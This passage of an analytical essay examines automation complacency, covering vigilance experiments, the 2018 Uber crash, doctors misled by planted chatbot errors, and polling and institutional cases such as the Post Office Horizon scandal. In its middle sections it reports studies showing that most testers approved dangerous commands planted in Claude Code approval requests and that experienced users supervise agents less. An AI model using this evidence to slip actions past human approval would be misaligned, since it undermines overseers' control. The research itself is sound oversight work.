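Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts are also prone to both problems, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Telling people to verify a system's advice does not give them a reason to expect errors. This may explain why instructions failed there, while a different introduction changed how closely people watched in the driving experiments. Körber and colleagues' wary drivers had a near miss during practice, which gave them a reason to expect errors.

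### Were these people careless?

Participants in the 1993 experiments had three tasks and were told to focus on two of them. The group with changing reliability caught far more failures than the group with constant automation, without steering noticeably worse. The people with constant automation therefore seem to have had attention to spare. This makes it harder to apply Moray's defence of imperfect monitoring, under which missing some gauge faults might have been reasonable if it helped them steer well.

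A more basic objection is that "complacency" describes what happened without explaining it. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that investigators can apply the word to almost any accident in which someone failed to notice something, and that no evidence could prove them wrong. The attention account is less open to this criticism because it makes testable predictions, such as that people will monitor well when they have nothing else to do. This held in the 1993 experiments, where people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, however reliable the automation was.

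Young and Stanton's proposal in *Attention and automation* fits less easily with that result. They think a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do, so an underworked operator has less available when something goes wrong. The two accounts may apply to different jobs. In the 1993 experiments, faults occurred more than once a minute, often enough to keep a person occupied. The supervisor of a self-driving car may wait months for a serious fault, and is much closer to the operator Bainbridge described.

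Others object to treating people mainly as the weak part of a system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few safety measures would work without the variability of human performance. An operator who departs from the routine may miss a gauge, but may also prevent an accident. Experiments that count only planted failures don't record accidents prevented this way, so they may underrate human supervision.

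The early experiments also used automation much less reliable than most current systems. Even the better version missed one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could still matter at 99% reliability or more, but a system that good would fail too rarely for a two-hour experiment to measure the effect. Researchers often have to rely on accidents to study rare failures.

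### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

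| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent but leaves the response to the operator |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer left |

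The operator was streaming a television show and glanced away from the road throughout the trip. The car travelled nearly 100 metres during her last look down. According to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*, investigators thought an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticized Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Uber had earlier used two operators in each car but removed the second. It could have reviewed recordings of operators' behavior but rarely did. It had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while the experimental system was driving, so there was no other safeguard if the operator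 looked away.

Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, calls this conclusion surprising. If people are known to be poor at watching reliable automation, it makes little sense to name one person's inattention as the main cause. The criticism is fair when the aim is to prevent accidents, because another operator in the same job might well have become inattentive too. Still, watching television goes well beyond the gradual loss of attention that Mackworth measured.

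The crash is good evidence that a person can stop watching without having been told that a car is safe. Uber was testing the system because it was unfinished, and employed the operator to deal with its failures. The NTSB also ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge about the system as factors. However, the operator put her phone in place at the start of the trip, so the 19 uneventful minutes before the crash did not cause her inattention. If experience caused it, that experience must have come from earlier trips.

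### Wrong advice from language models

Language models differ from the automation in these cases because their users mostly read text, and wrong text can look just like correct text. A study of doctors suggests that people can accept a lot of wrong advice even without a long run of good advice beforehand.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT along with their usual sources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors.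 After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all the harm occurred in the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

No group worked without ChatGPT, so the study can't show how much worse the misled doctors did than they would have done alone. Some of the difference may simply be because they didn't get three pieces of good advice.

For office work, the clearest comparison with an unaided group comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without the model gave the wrong answer 15.5% of the time. Those with it were wrong 30% of the time, or 40% if they had also been trained to use it. A current model might solve that problem easily, but the experiment shows what can happen when people don't realize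 that a capable system can't do the task they've given it.

A survey suggests that confidence in AI goes with less checking in ordinary office work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking and did not count the errors they missed.

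*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a much larger experiment that recorded behaviour directly. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent that writes and runs software, and it can ask its user to approve a command before running it. The researchers had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

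The attention account predicts this decline, since the testers had approved one harmless command after another. But experience may not explain all of it. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous command at random, and testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who read less.

The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands. Someone whose own files were at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that approval requests work badly, because it was arguing for asking users less often. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and if they had caught twice as many, they would still have approved nearly three quarters of them.

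### Do experienced users supervise coding agents less?

Records of ordinary use show what people do when their own work is at stake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude Code does between starting and stopping.)

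The first trend alone would suggest complacency, but Anthropic argues that the two together show people supervising differently, by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Similarly, a manager who trusts a new employee enough to stop reading every email is still supervising if they step in when a project goes badly.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less positive, pointing out that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Anthropic considers a session of four turns typical. If each turn had a 9% chance of being interrupted, about 69% of such sessions would have no interruptions. With a 5% chance, about 81% would have none.

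The rise in interruptions might also disappear if measured per action instead of per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that each instruction typically set off about five actions when it came from a novice and about 12 when it came from an expert. If new users behaved like the novices and experienced users like the experts, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This comparison is rough because Anthropic rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience with Claude Code. But people could interrupt more turns while supervising each action less.

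Users also interrupt for reasons other than oversight. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

Anthropic acknowledges several other explanations for the two trends. Experienced users may take on harder projects, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some new users may have approved each step only because they had not yet changed the settings. People who reached 750 sessions within about five months of signing up were using the program roughly five times a day. They may have been unusually enthusiastic from the start, in which case experience did not make them more trusting.

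Some evidence suggests that people who delegate more are right to do so. Novices' sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, and experts' sessions did so about twice as often. Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into trouble. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

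These success rates can't rule out complacency, though. Anthropic had an AI model judge whether each session succeeded from its record, using signs such as passed tests, saved code and satisfied comments from the user. A session could show all of these signs and still contain an error that nobody noticed. To find out whether experienced users miss more failures, Anthropic would have to know where the failures were, as it did in the study with testers.

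Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which could be consistent with careful reading. If only one request in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reader would approve 99%. Users also reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't agree to everything. They may reject a plan just because they want something different, but plans are also easier to understand than a long command, and a bad plan can waste an afternoon.

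Whether it makes sense to read every request depends on how common the dangerous ones are and how much harm they do. Suppose that reading a request takes five seconds and always reveals a dangerous command, and that one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Reading 10,000 requests takes about 14 hours, so it saves time only if approving a dangerous command would waste more than 14 hours on average. Losing a customer database could easily waste that much time, though losing a scratch file would not. Approving everything may therefore be sensible on a hobby project but reckless on a company's main system.

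Unlike approving each step beforehand, watching for trouble and then intervening works only if the damage is reversible or slow. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People who have given up approving each step might do well to keep approving the irreversible ones.

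Moving away from approving every step looks sensible overall, mainly because people are bad at it. The planted commands show that people approve many steps without really checking them, so experienced users give up less protection than it seems when they turn approvals off. It is much less clear that they replace approvals with effective supervision. An interruption rate of 9% could reflect close attention to a good system or occasional glances at a mediocre one.

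### How much room is left for depictions?

Experience explains why people become less vigilant better than it explains how vigilant they are at the start. Even early in the session, about 83% of the testers failed to refuse a dangerous command, and the later decline in vigilance raised that share by only about 12 percentage points. The doctors also accepted wrong advice within a single sitting in which half the recommendations were wrong.

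Depictions are only one possible reason for this low starting point. People have spent decades clicking "OK" in software that almost never harmed them. Many had also used ChatGPT or a coding agent and found it helpful. Some testers may not have recognized the command as dangerous, and others may not have cared. Participants in these studies weren't asked what they had seen or read about AI, so the results can't show how much of the starting point comes from advertisements or films.

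A depiction could still matter by delaying the first check. Suppose a system errs in 5% of its outputs, but an advertisement has convinced someone that the rate is 1%. In the earlier two-minute example, this person doesn't check, because 1% is below the 3.3% threshold. Suppose also that they are about as confident as if they had already examined 50 outputs. If they checked the next 100 anyway and found five errors, their estimate would rise to about 3.7%, and they would start checking regularly.

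Without those checks, they learn only from errors that surface on their own. If every error surfaces immediately, they will reach the same estimate after wasting about five hours. If the errors surface months later, or never, their estimate may stay close to 1%.

A depiction could also help people explain away a first failure. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) found that people who saw a decision aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, people trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An advertisement that calls a chatbot's mistakes rare glitches, or a news story that blames them on an old version, might have a similar effect. The result also means an honest explanation can increase reliance too much if it leaves out how often the errors occur.

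A few experiments separate what people believe beforehand from what they experience, but most vary only one of the two.

| Research | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Whether the automation's reliability changed over time, with the same instructions for everyone | People detected 82% of failures with changing reliability and 33% with constant reliability |
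| Jones and colleagues | Whether the AI assistant had been right or wrong, and whether people learned the correct answers | Reliance clearly followed the assistant's record only when people got feedback |
| AAA Foundation | The name and description of the same car | Drivers' attention differed, and many differences in belief persisted or grew after a drive |
| Li and colleagues | Both the car's reliability and the wording of its description | The main effects came from the car's reliability |

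These results suggest that experience has a larger effect than words when people can see how well a system is doing. Li and colleagues' drivers could learn over 16 trips whether the car worked, while the AAA Foundation's drivers took only one trip and couldn't.

Nobody appears to have given people different introductions to the same AI system and then followed them for months. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, early differences in how closely people check the system could shrink, because uneventful use makes everyone less watchful, or they could last, because people who check less at first notice fewer of the failures that would have made them more careful.

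## Does a worried public check AI more carefully?

Polls show that people are worried about AI, particularly in the United States, which suggests that reassuring depictions haven't lulled them. But someone can worry about a technology and still accept its answers unchecked, and limited evidence suggests that worry does little to make people check more carefully.

### Rising use among worried Americans

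Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 52% said that the growing role of AI in everyday life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 37% in 2021. Only 9% were mainly excited, and 37% felt both equally.

Other survey questions also show public worry about AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults about the pace of AI's development, and 63% said it was advancing "too quickly" while 2% said "too slowly". In the same survey, 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and 16% expected it to be positive. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, while 9% think it does more good than harm. In a poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found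 that 58% of Americans don't trust AI much or at all.

Most Americans also doubt that others are handling the problem. In Pew's February survey, 67% had "not too much" or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had as little confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that majorities favored government regulation of AI and testing by independent experts.

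None of this has kept people away from AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults now use chatbots, and about half of those users use them daily. Pew's figures for ChatGPT use go back furthest and can be compared with its figures for concern.

| US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
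| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Before 2026, Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, but in 2026 it asked whether they ever use it. The newer wording is narrower, so the real growth may be larger than the table shows.

Young adults use AI more than older adults do, and they have become more worried about it. The share of people under 30 who are mainly concerned about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57% versus 28%).

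### What people report about their own checking

The largest survey on checking is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. The researchers asked employees how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating the information. The headline result was that 66% said they had done this.

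That figure includes 24% who said they did it "rarely". The other 42% did it at least sometimes, and the 34% outside the figure said they never did. Even the 42% aren't necessarily careless, because the survey didn't ask what the output was for, and an employee who asks a chatbot for a synonym loses little by not checking it.

Among employees, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, although for 25% this had happened rarely. 76% of students said they had relied on AI without checking it, a higher share than among employees. Only about half of employees said they regularly took steps such as verifying AI output before using it or considering the tool's limitations.

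In principle, people want humans to stay in control, as Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found. When Gillespie and colleagues asked how managers should divide decisions such as hiring and promotion between people and AI, 88% of employees wanted people to have at least half the say. But many of them apparently don't exercise that much control over what a chatbot writes for them.

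Public scepticism may do little to change how carefully people check AI, as Australia shows. It is one of the two countries where people accept AI least, with at most 17% reporting high acceptance, compared with 33% across all 47 countries. Yet 57% of Australian employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, only nine points below the international figure, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) summary for the country. The share who said AI had led them into mistakes was 59%, slightly above average, though people who are suspicious of a tool may also be quicker to blame it.

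Gillespie and colleagues also tested which attitudes go with critical engagement, their term for habits like verifying output and weighing a tool's limits. Among employees who were alike in the other respects measured, those who trusted AI more reported less critical engagement (coefficient −0.24). Self-rated AI literacy had the strongest relationship (0.41). People who had seen AI do harm at work, such as added stress or privacy risks, were barely more critical than others (0.06). That last result is the survey's closest test of whether worry makes people careful.

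A rough calculation suggests that falling trust could make employees only slightly more critical of AI. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while the share of people who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. If the standard deviation of people's answers is about 1.5 points, that is a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in willingness. If the coefficient of −0.24 is standardized and reflects cause and effect, critical engagement would then have risen by about 0.05 standard deviations. A randomly chosen employee from the later year would be more critical than one from the earlier year about 51% of the time.

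### Why worry and unchecked use go together

Much of the worry is about problems that checking AI's answers can't fix. In Pew's 2026 surveys, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and the same share expected it to make their personal information less secure. Fear of being replaced doesn't give an accountant a reason to check a chatbot's summary more carefully. It may even lead people to check less, since 48% of the employees in the international survey were concerned about being left behind if they didn't use AI.

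People also distinguish between what AI does to society and how well it works. Across the 47 countries, 65% thought AI systems could provide accurate and reliable output, while 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. Gallup's results suggest that these two opinions are moving in opposite directions in the United States. Americans still rate AI below people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. But the share who think it is worse than a person has fallen by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, even though general attitudes have become more negative since last year.

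Public opinion of how well AI performs probably matters most for oversight, because trust in performance was the only kind of trust associated with less looking in Sato and colleagues' analysis. A public that thinks AI is bad for the country but increasingly good at medicine might therefore check its medical answers less each year. Among American chatbot users, 42% already ask for medical advice.

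Some worried people respond by avoiding chatbots. Pew asked the 51% of adults who don't use them why, and 45% of this group, or about 23% of all adults, said a major reason was that they don't trust the information to be accurate. Larger shares cited a lack of interest (60%) and concern about their personal information (54%).

When wary people avoid AI, the remaining users are more trusting on average, so public worry can rise while the average user checks less. Suppose ten people use a chatbot. Five are wary and check 80% of its answers, and five are trusting and check 20%, so the average is 50%. If three of the wary users quit, the average among the remaining seven falls to about 37%, although nobody has become less careful.

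Avoiding AI completely is difficult. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least one adult in ten reads AI summaries without using chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one. Internationally, 47% of people didn't know that social media relies on AI, so they could hardly decide to check that AI more closely.

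At work, people also have to fit checking around deadlines. Employees who felt more strain reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. Strain may lead people to check less, or complacent use may add to the strain by leaving them more problems to fix. Either way, if a manager sets a target that employees can reach only by skipping checks, both worried and unworried employees will skip them.

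### Does knowing more about AI make people warier?

Teaching people about AI is a common proposal for making them more careful. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found some support for it in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), which combines country-level data with six further studies. They tested people's knowledge with questions that had right and wrong answers, and asked how willing they were to use AI. People who knew less were usually more willing. For example, American undergraduates with lower scores were more likely to report using AI for their assignments.

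People who scored lower on knowledge of AI thought it was less capable and less ethical, and they were more afraid of it, so overestimating AI doesn't explain their interest in using it. They were more likely to see AI as magical, which made them want to use it for tasks that seem to need a human mind, such as writing a poem. For tasks that don't inspire this kind of awe, such as analysing test results, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

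So a person can fear AI, doubt its abilities and still want to use it. This casts doubt on the hope that frightening stories will make people cautious. It also casts doubt on the view that friendly stories do harm by making AI seem competent, since wonder seems to attract people even when they don't believe AI is competent.

Gillespie and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. AI literacy was the strongest predictor of how often employees used AI, with a coefficient of 0.46. But people rated their own literacy, including whether they felt informed about AI and could skilfully use it in daily activities. People who use AI every day will agree that they can use it, so part of the relationship comes from how the questions were worded. A test of AI knowledge would avoid this problem. It might also give a different picture of what people know, since 55% of those surveyed believed they could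 evaluate the accuracy of AI responses but only 39% had any training in AI.

The two sets of results also concern different stages of using AI. Tully and colleagues mainly studied whether people want AI to do something. A knowledgeable person may be more reluctant to hand over a task and better at judging the results, or may hand over only routine tasks and stop checking the results. Measuring willingness to use AI doesn't show which of these happens.

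### Japan's friendly robots

Writers often use fiction to explain Japanese attitudes to robots. They say the Japanese welcome machines that Americans fear because Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy and with Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a schoolboy, while Americans grew up with the Terminator. If this were right, it would be evidence that friendly stories can change a whole country's outlook.

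Recent figures from Japan don't fit the idea that reassuring characters like Astro Boy make people trust AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 28% of people in Japan were willing to trust AI, compared with 46% across all 47 countries surveyed. Japan's figure was one of the two lowest. In Japan, 70% of people felt worried about AI and 37% felt excited. The share willing to rely on AI fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024. Astro Boy has been famous since the 1950s, so his fame can't explain why that share halved in two years.

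The claim might apply only to robots with faces, not to software. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested that version in 2007. They gave 467 people from seven countries the same questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots that Riek and colleagues later used with filmgoers. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. Half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they didn't represent their countries. Still, a large national difference in the expected direction should have been at least partly visible in the results.

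Other polls make Japan look calmer. In the market research company Ipsos's 2023 survey, people in Japan, South Korea and eastern Europe were the least nervous about AI. Ipsos (2026) sets Japan apart from both the enthusiastic Asian countries and the nervous English-speaking ones. The polls probably conflict partly because they asked different questions. Gillespie and colleagues counted anyone who felt at least "moderately" worried, and someone with mild misgivings might choose that answer without agreeing that AI makes them nervous.

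How excited people say they are about AI depends heavily on how the question is asked. In South Korea, 74% of people told Ipsos they were excited about AI. But when Pew Research Center asked people in many countries whether they were more excited or more concerned, no country had more than 30% who were mainly excited. Pew also let people answer that they felt both equally, and in many countries more people chose that than said they were mainly excited. Ipsos measured excitement and nervousness separately, so the same person could report both. In India, 79% said they were excited and 63% said they were nervous.

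Survey results also depend on who answers. Gillespie and colleagues rank India among the countries where people feel they know most about AI, but Pew found that only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about it, compared with about half of people in Japan. Online surveys mostly reach educated people with internet access, who differ more from the rest of the population in India than in Japan.

Even with perfect polls, comparing countries couldn't isolate the effect of stories, because countries with different fiction also differ in wealth, age, schooling, employment and government. Trust differs widely by national income, with 57% of people in emerging economies willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Nigeria has the highest trust, at 79%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers more to people who lack access to doctors, teachers or good information.

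Japanese and American audiences have also seen each other's fiction. American television broadcast *Astro Boy* in the 1960s, and Japanese audiences have seen *The Terminator*. Writers respond to their audiences too, so a country that already liked machines might produce stories with friendlier robots. To find an effect of the stories, researchers would need to compare people who saw different ones for reasons unrelated to their attitudes toward machines. This might happen if a cartoon reached one region of a country several years before another.

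### Can people report their own vigilance?

To show whether worried people check AI more carefully, a poll must measure both worry and checking well. Gillespie and colleagues' survey was anonymous, but they warn that people may still have understated their complacent use because it looks bad. People also remember tracing a false citation better than they remember the answers they accepted without thinking.

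It is also unclear what counts as evaluating. Someone who reads an answer and finds it plausible may sincerely report having evaluated it. Many of the testers who approved Anthropic's planted commands might have said they had reviewed them.

The answers from employees with AI training are hard to interpret. They were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI. But they were also more likely to say they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Perhaps they check important work and accept the rest unchecked, which would be sensible. Or perhaps training teaches people to see an unchecked answer as a lapse, so they report more lapses without committing more, while someone who has never thought about checking might sincerely report none.

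Most research on public attitudes to AI has the weakness that it doesn't observe people using a system. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and another 12% on experiments within surveys. The other methods it lists are interviews and other qualitative work, analyses of news and social media, theory, and literature reviews, with no category for watching people use a system.

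Browsing records show what people do more directly than surveys. Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb (2025) analysed the records of 900 US adults who had agreed to share them. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Many of these searches were surely too trivial to need a click, and some people could judge the summary from what they already knew. But 1% is far lower than any rate of checking that people report in surveys.

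The records don't show whether the worried people clicked more. Researchers could find out by asking the same 900 people how concerned they are about AI and how often they expect its summaries to be wrong, then comparing their answers with their clicks. With that many people, they would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09.

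## Do reassuring accounts make governments and courts less watchful?

A reassuring account of a technology could do more harm by convincing one official than by convincing a thousand users, because a regulator who cancels an inspection leaves everyone who uses the product less protected. But no experiment has followed an institution from a depiction to fewer checks and then to a missed failure. The evidence is mainly case history, in which several things usually changed at once. It is also selective, because writers retell the story of a president who saw a film and later signed a directive, but nobody records the films that presidents watched and forgot.

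### How a depiction could reach an institution

Officials see the same films and headlines as everyone else, so a reassuring depiction of AI might change what they believe. It might also influence them through voters, since a minister has little reason to pay for inspectors when the public is calm. In the United States, however, majorities tell pollsters they want AI regulation, so public calm can't explain much about current policy there.

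Regulators also depend on companies to explain how products work. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the US Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. As a result, the agency left the software out of a key report, and it was also missing from pilots' manuals. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's account was private rather than a public depiction, but the case shows that a seller's description can directly reduce checking when a regulator has few other sources.

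A legal presumption can reduce checking without changing anyone's beliefs. If the law presumes that a machine works unless someone produces evidence that it doesn't, a judge who distrusts computers still has to start by treating a printout as reliable. Institutions can also challenge reassuring depictions, as California did with Tesla's product names.

### Civilian nuclear power in the 1950s

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, proposing that countries share nuclear materials for civilian use. The next year, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety.

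Disney broadcast *Our Friend the Atom* in January 1957, with help from the US Navy and the company that built the first nuclear submarine. The film compares nuclear energy to a genie that a fisherman releases from a bottle. The genie threatens to kill the fisherman, so the fisherman tricks him back inside and lets him out again only in return for three wishes. The film is less reassuring than its title, because the genie becomes a friend only after the fisherman has found a way to control him.

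The commission sometimes put growth ahead of caution. In 1955 one of its members, Willard Libby, warned that unnecessary regulation could kill nuclear power before it got started. In August 1956 the commission let a company start building the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers thought there was too little information to show that it would be safe there. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966.

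Disney's broadcast can't have caused that decision, because the commission issued the permit five months before it aired. Historians put more weight on the commission's double role and on Cold War rivalry. In *Controlling the Atom* (1984), George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker describe officials who took safety seriously but feared that strict rules would discourage an industry that barely existed. Brian Balogh argues in *Chain Reaction* (1991) that officials and experts had to create demand for nuclear power because there was so little demand already. If so, the officials' enthusiasm produced both the promotion and the lenient regulation, and the two would have occurred together even if no regulator had believed the promotion.

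Officials also had alarming information. In March 1957, the commission published a study estimating that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Later that year, Congress capped compensation for any one accident at $560 million, 8% of the estimated property damage, so that companies would keep building reactors.

Years without a serious accident seem to have reassured regulators more than films did. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the belief that nuclear plants were safe had grown into a conviction because they had run for so long without hurting the public. Something similar happens to people who supervise reliable automation. The commission also found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over safety regulation in 1975, kept traces of the old promotional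 attitude.

Japan provides better evidence that public reassurance can weaken oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency partly blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster on a widespread assumption that Japanese nuclear plants were too safe for such an accident to happen. The plant's owner, TEPCO, admitted in 2012 that it had worried that adding protections against severe accidents might make local people think the existing plants were unsafe.

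TEPCO's reassuring message could do harm even if nobody at the company believed it. Once TEPCO had told the public that its plants were safe enough, preparing for a disaster would have seemed to contradict that message. TEPCO gave this explanation after the accident, though, and better protection would also have cost money. An AI company that advertises its product as dependable might similarly be reluctant to add a prominent warning, because it would seem to contradict the advertising.

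### The Post Office and the computer that courts presumed was right

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer had been working. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, leaving courts to apply the presumption instead (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the change. It thought most computer errors were either obvious at once or the fault of whoever typed in the data.

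At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. The Post Office relied on the presumption when it prosecuted hundreds of people for theft and fraud, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). In December 2019, a High Court judge ruled that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament annulled hundreds of the convictions.

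Mayer Brown reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The presumption may not explain this rise from about eight a year to more than 50. A faulty accounting system would have led to more prosecutions under the old rule too. Most of the 90 earlier convictions came after Horizon's first use in 1996, so the rise probably began before the law changed.

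The old rule was also easy to satisfy. In a 1993 case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. The Post Office could presumably have found a Fujitsu engineer to give similar evidence about Horizon.

Because of the presumption, subpostmasters had to find evidence that Horizon was unreliable. Counsel magazine's *The presumption that computers are reliable* notes that the threshold for challenging the presumption is low in principle. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults, so most subpostmasters had nothing to challenge it with. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it mainly blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose what it knew. The presumption seems to have made that secrecy more damaging, because the Post Office could win without proving that Horizon was reliable.

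A general belief that computers work is also a poor guide to the cases that reach court. Suppose that in a year Horizon wrongly reports a shortfall at 50 of 10,000 branches and correctly reports one at another 50, where staff have stolen money. Horizon is right about 99.5% of branches, but prosecutors look only at the 100 with a reported shortfall, and it is wrong about half of those. In the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, whom a jury wrongly convicted of theft, the prosecution described Horizon as a proven system that thousands of branches had used for years. Even if most of those branches had no trouble, that was weak evidence that Horizon was right about hers.

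It is hard to know whether reassuring depictions helped to create the presumption. Harold Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* connects the scandal to a wider habit of buying exciting new systems instead of studying why the old ones failed. That is plausible, but the presumption originally applied to mechanical instruments, which people trusted long before computers were advertised. The Post Office also repeatedly told the public that Horizon was robust, but nobody has measured whether this influenced juries.

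Reform has been slow. New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence in January 2025. The ministry acknowledged in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that Horizon had exposed the limits of the presumption. The presumption was still law later that year, when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent change after the public inquiry's first report.

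If the presumption were abolished completely, a drunk driver could demand proof that a breathalyser's software was sound, and courts would spend time on thousands of readings that were almost all correct. Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a less burdensome rule in 2020. Prosecutors would first have to disclose a system's known faults, error logs and security records, and would have to prove the system's reliability only if that material raised doubts. This rule would have suited the Horizon cases, where the evidence existed but the defendants couldn't see it.

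### President Reagan and *WarGames*

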